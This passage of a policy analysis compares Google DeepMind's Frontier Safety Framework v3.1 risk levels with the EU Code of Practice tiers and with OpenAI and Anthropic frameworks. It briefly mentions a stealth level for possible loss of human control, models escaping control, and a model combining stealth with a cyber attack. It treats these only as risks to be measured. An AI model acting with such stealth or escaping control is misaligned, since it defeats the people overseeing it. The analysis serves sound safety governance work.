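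Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for similar uncertainties, but crossing one leads to a response plan. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it foresees that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release before going further. In effect, the Code imposes a duty when a model is approaching unacceptable risk, while version 3.1 imposes a similar duty only once a model has reached a TCL or CCL.

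### Whether TCLs can serve as EU tiers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework never mentions the Code or its tiers, so the company has not publicly claimed that TCLs or CCLs are meant to serve as those tiers. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for their duties under California's SB 53 and the EU rules, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to. Anthropic called its separate document a Frontier Compliance Framework. With a single document, Google DeepMind avoids the risk of making different promises to regulators and to everyone else, but readers have to work out which passages are meant to satisfy which law.

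The wording of version 3.1 suggests that Google DeepMind wrote it with the Code in mind. Both texts address the chance that safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Both call for an early review when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of its framework, or its adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The Code also requires light tests at chosen points in a model's life, which is roughly what Google DeepMind does after a round of post-training. The company called its Argon document a Safety & Security Report, and the Code asks for a Safety and Security Model Report.

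Both TCLs meet the Code's first condition because they refer to what a model can do. It is less clear that they are measurable, which the Code also requires, because one does not define the boundary of severe harm and the other has no pass mark. Google could answer that its early warning evaluations measure them, but it would then have to show the regulator which results mean a model has reached a TCL.

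A TCL can't help much with the requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached. While the model is below the CCL, the CCL meets the requirement. Once the model reaches the CCL, the company needs a tier above it, and TCLs are set below it.

Google may already have this problem with Argon. The company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL or, for biological weapons, the CBRN CCL, and version 3.1 has no higher level for either. The two CCLs for AI research could still count as higher tiers for loss of control, though they measure research progress rather than a greater ability to escape control.

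Google could argue that both CCLs still count as tiers Argon hasn't reached, because the model has not definitely reached either one. That argument would be weaker under the Code than under version 3.1, because the safety margin exists to deal with this sort of uncertainty. Google may also have defined further tiers that it hasn't published. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and the unredacted version could include the missing estimates of when models will reach higher levels.

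TCLs are more useful for another part of the Code, which requires a signatory to judge whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. A model might be slightly below the CCL in several domains and be able to combine its capabilities, for example by using stealth in a cyber attack. With only CCLs, the company would record that the model had reached no level. With a TCL in each domain, it would have to consider several significant risks, and might notice that the combined risk is greater. The GovAI researcher also wants Google DeepMind to explain how it will assess and communicate the overall risk from its models, and cites Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

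A signatory's model report must also include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case wanted the same thing, but version 3.1 doesn't require it at a TCL.

### Levels for lesser harm and levels for nearness

Intermediate levels either mark a less serious harm that a model could already cause or indicate that the model is close to a more serious level, regardless of what it can do today.

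| Kind | Level | What it marks | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser harm | Google DeepMind's CBRN TCL | Significant but not severe harm | A decision on whether to accept the remaining risk before external release |
| Lesser harm | Google DeepMind's stealth TCL | Possible significant loss of human control | The same decision, also before high-risk internal use, and periodic reassessment |
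| Lesser harm | OpenAI's High for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Severe harm by existing routes | Security controls, and sufficient safeguards before release |
| Lesser harm | Anthropic's CB-1 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Nearness | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | A CCL that a model may soon reach | A closer analysis and a response plan |
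| Nearness | OpenAI's High for AI self-improvement | The possible start of faster AI research | Security controls |
| Nearness | Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomy | Progress towards automating AI research | Closer testing and work on security |
| Nearness | Yellow lines | A red line ahead | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Nearness | The EU Code's safety margin | A tier that the model may have reached or may soon reach | Treating the risk as if the model were at the tier |

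The EU's risk tiers can belong to either group, depending on how a company defines them, and the stealth TCL has features of both.

"Lesser" is relative in this table, since only the two TCLs apply to harm that the developer itself considers less than severe.

Levels for lesser harm better protect people from current models. They specify the harm a company has to prevent, so it can choose and test safeguards against it. They also allow better comparisons between companies, because a chemical attack on one building does the same damage whichever model helped. Participants at an expert meeting described by AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, favoured tiers that connect dangerous capabilities to expected harm, with numbers where possible. Such tiers show what risk a system poses and whether a safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe.

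The main weakness of levels for lesser harm is that they are unreliable warnings of anything worse. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity, but no one planned that interval, and the next one could be much shorter. The CBRN TCL gave no warning of the biological CCL. Nearly every new model can also end up above a level for lesser harm, as might happen with a cyber TCL.

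Levels defined by nearness to a more serious level are better for planning, because a company can choose how much warning they provide. They also let a company prepare for a danger before it has worked out all the details, as Anthropic did with a checkpoint based on ordinary programming tasks. But these levels depend on a forecast, and they can be too early or too late without anyone knowing until a model reaches the more serious level. They are also hard to compare between companies, because a company that tests every month needs less warning than one that tests twice a year.

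Different evidence shows whether a TCL or an alert threshold is too high. If attackers do significant damage with models that a company had placed below its TCL, the TCL is probably too high. If a model goes from below an alert threshold to above the CCL between two assessments, the alert threshold was too high, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that uses one level for both purposes can't correct both errors by moving it, since earlier warning may require a lower level than the harm does.
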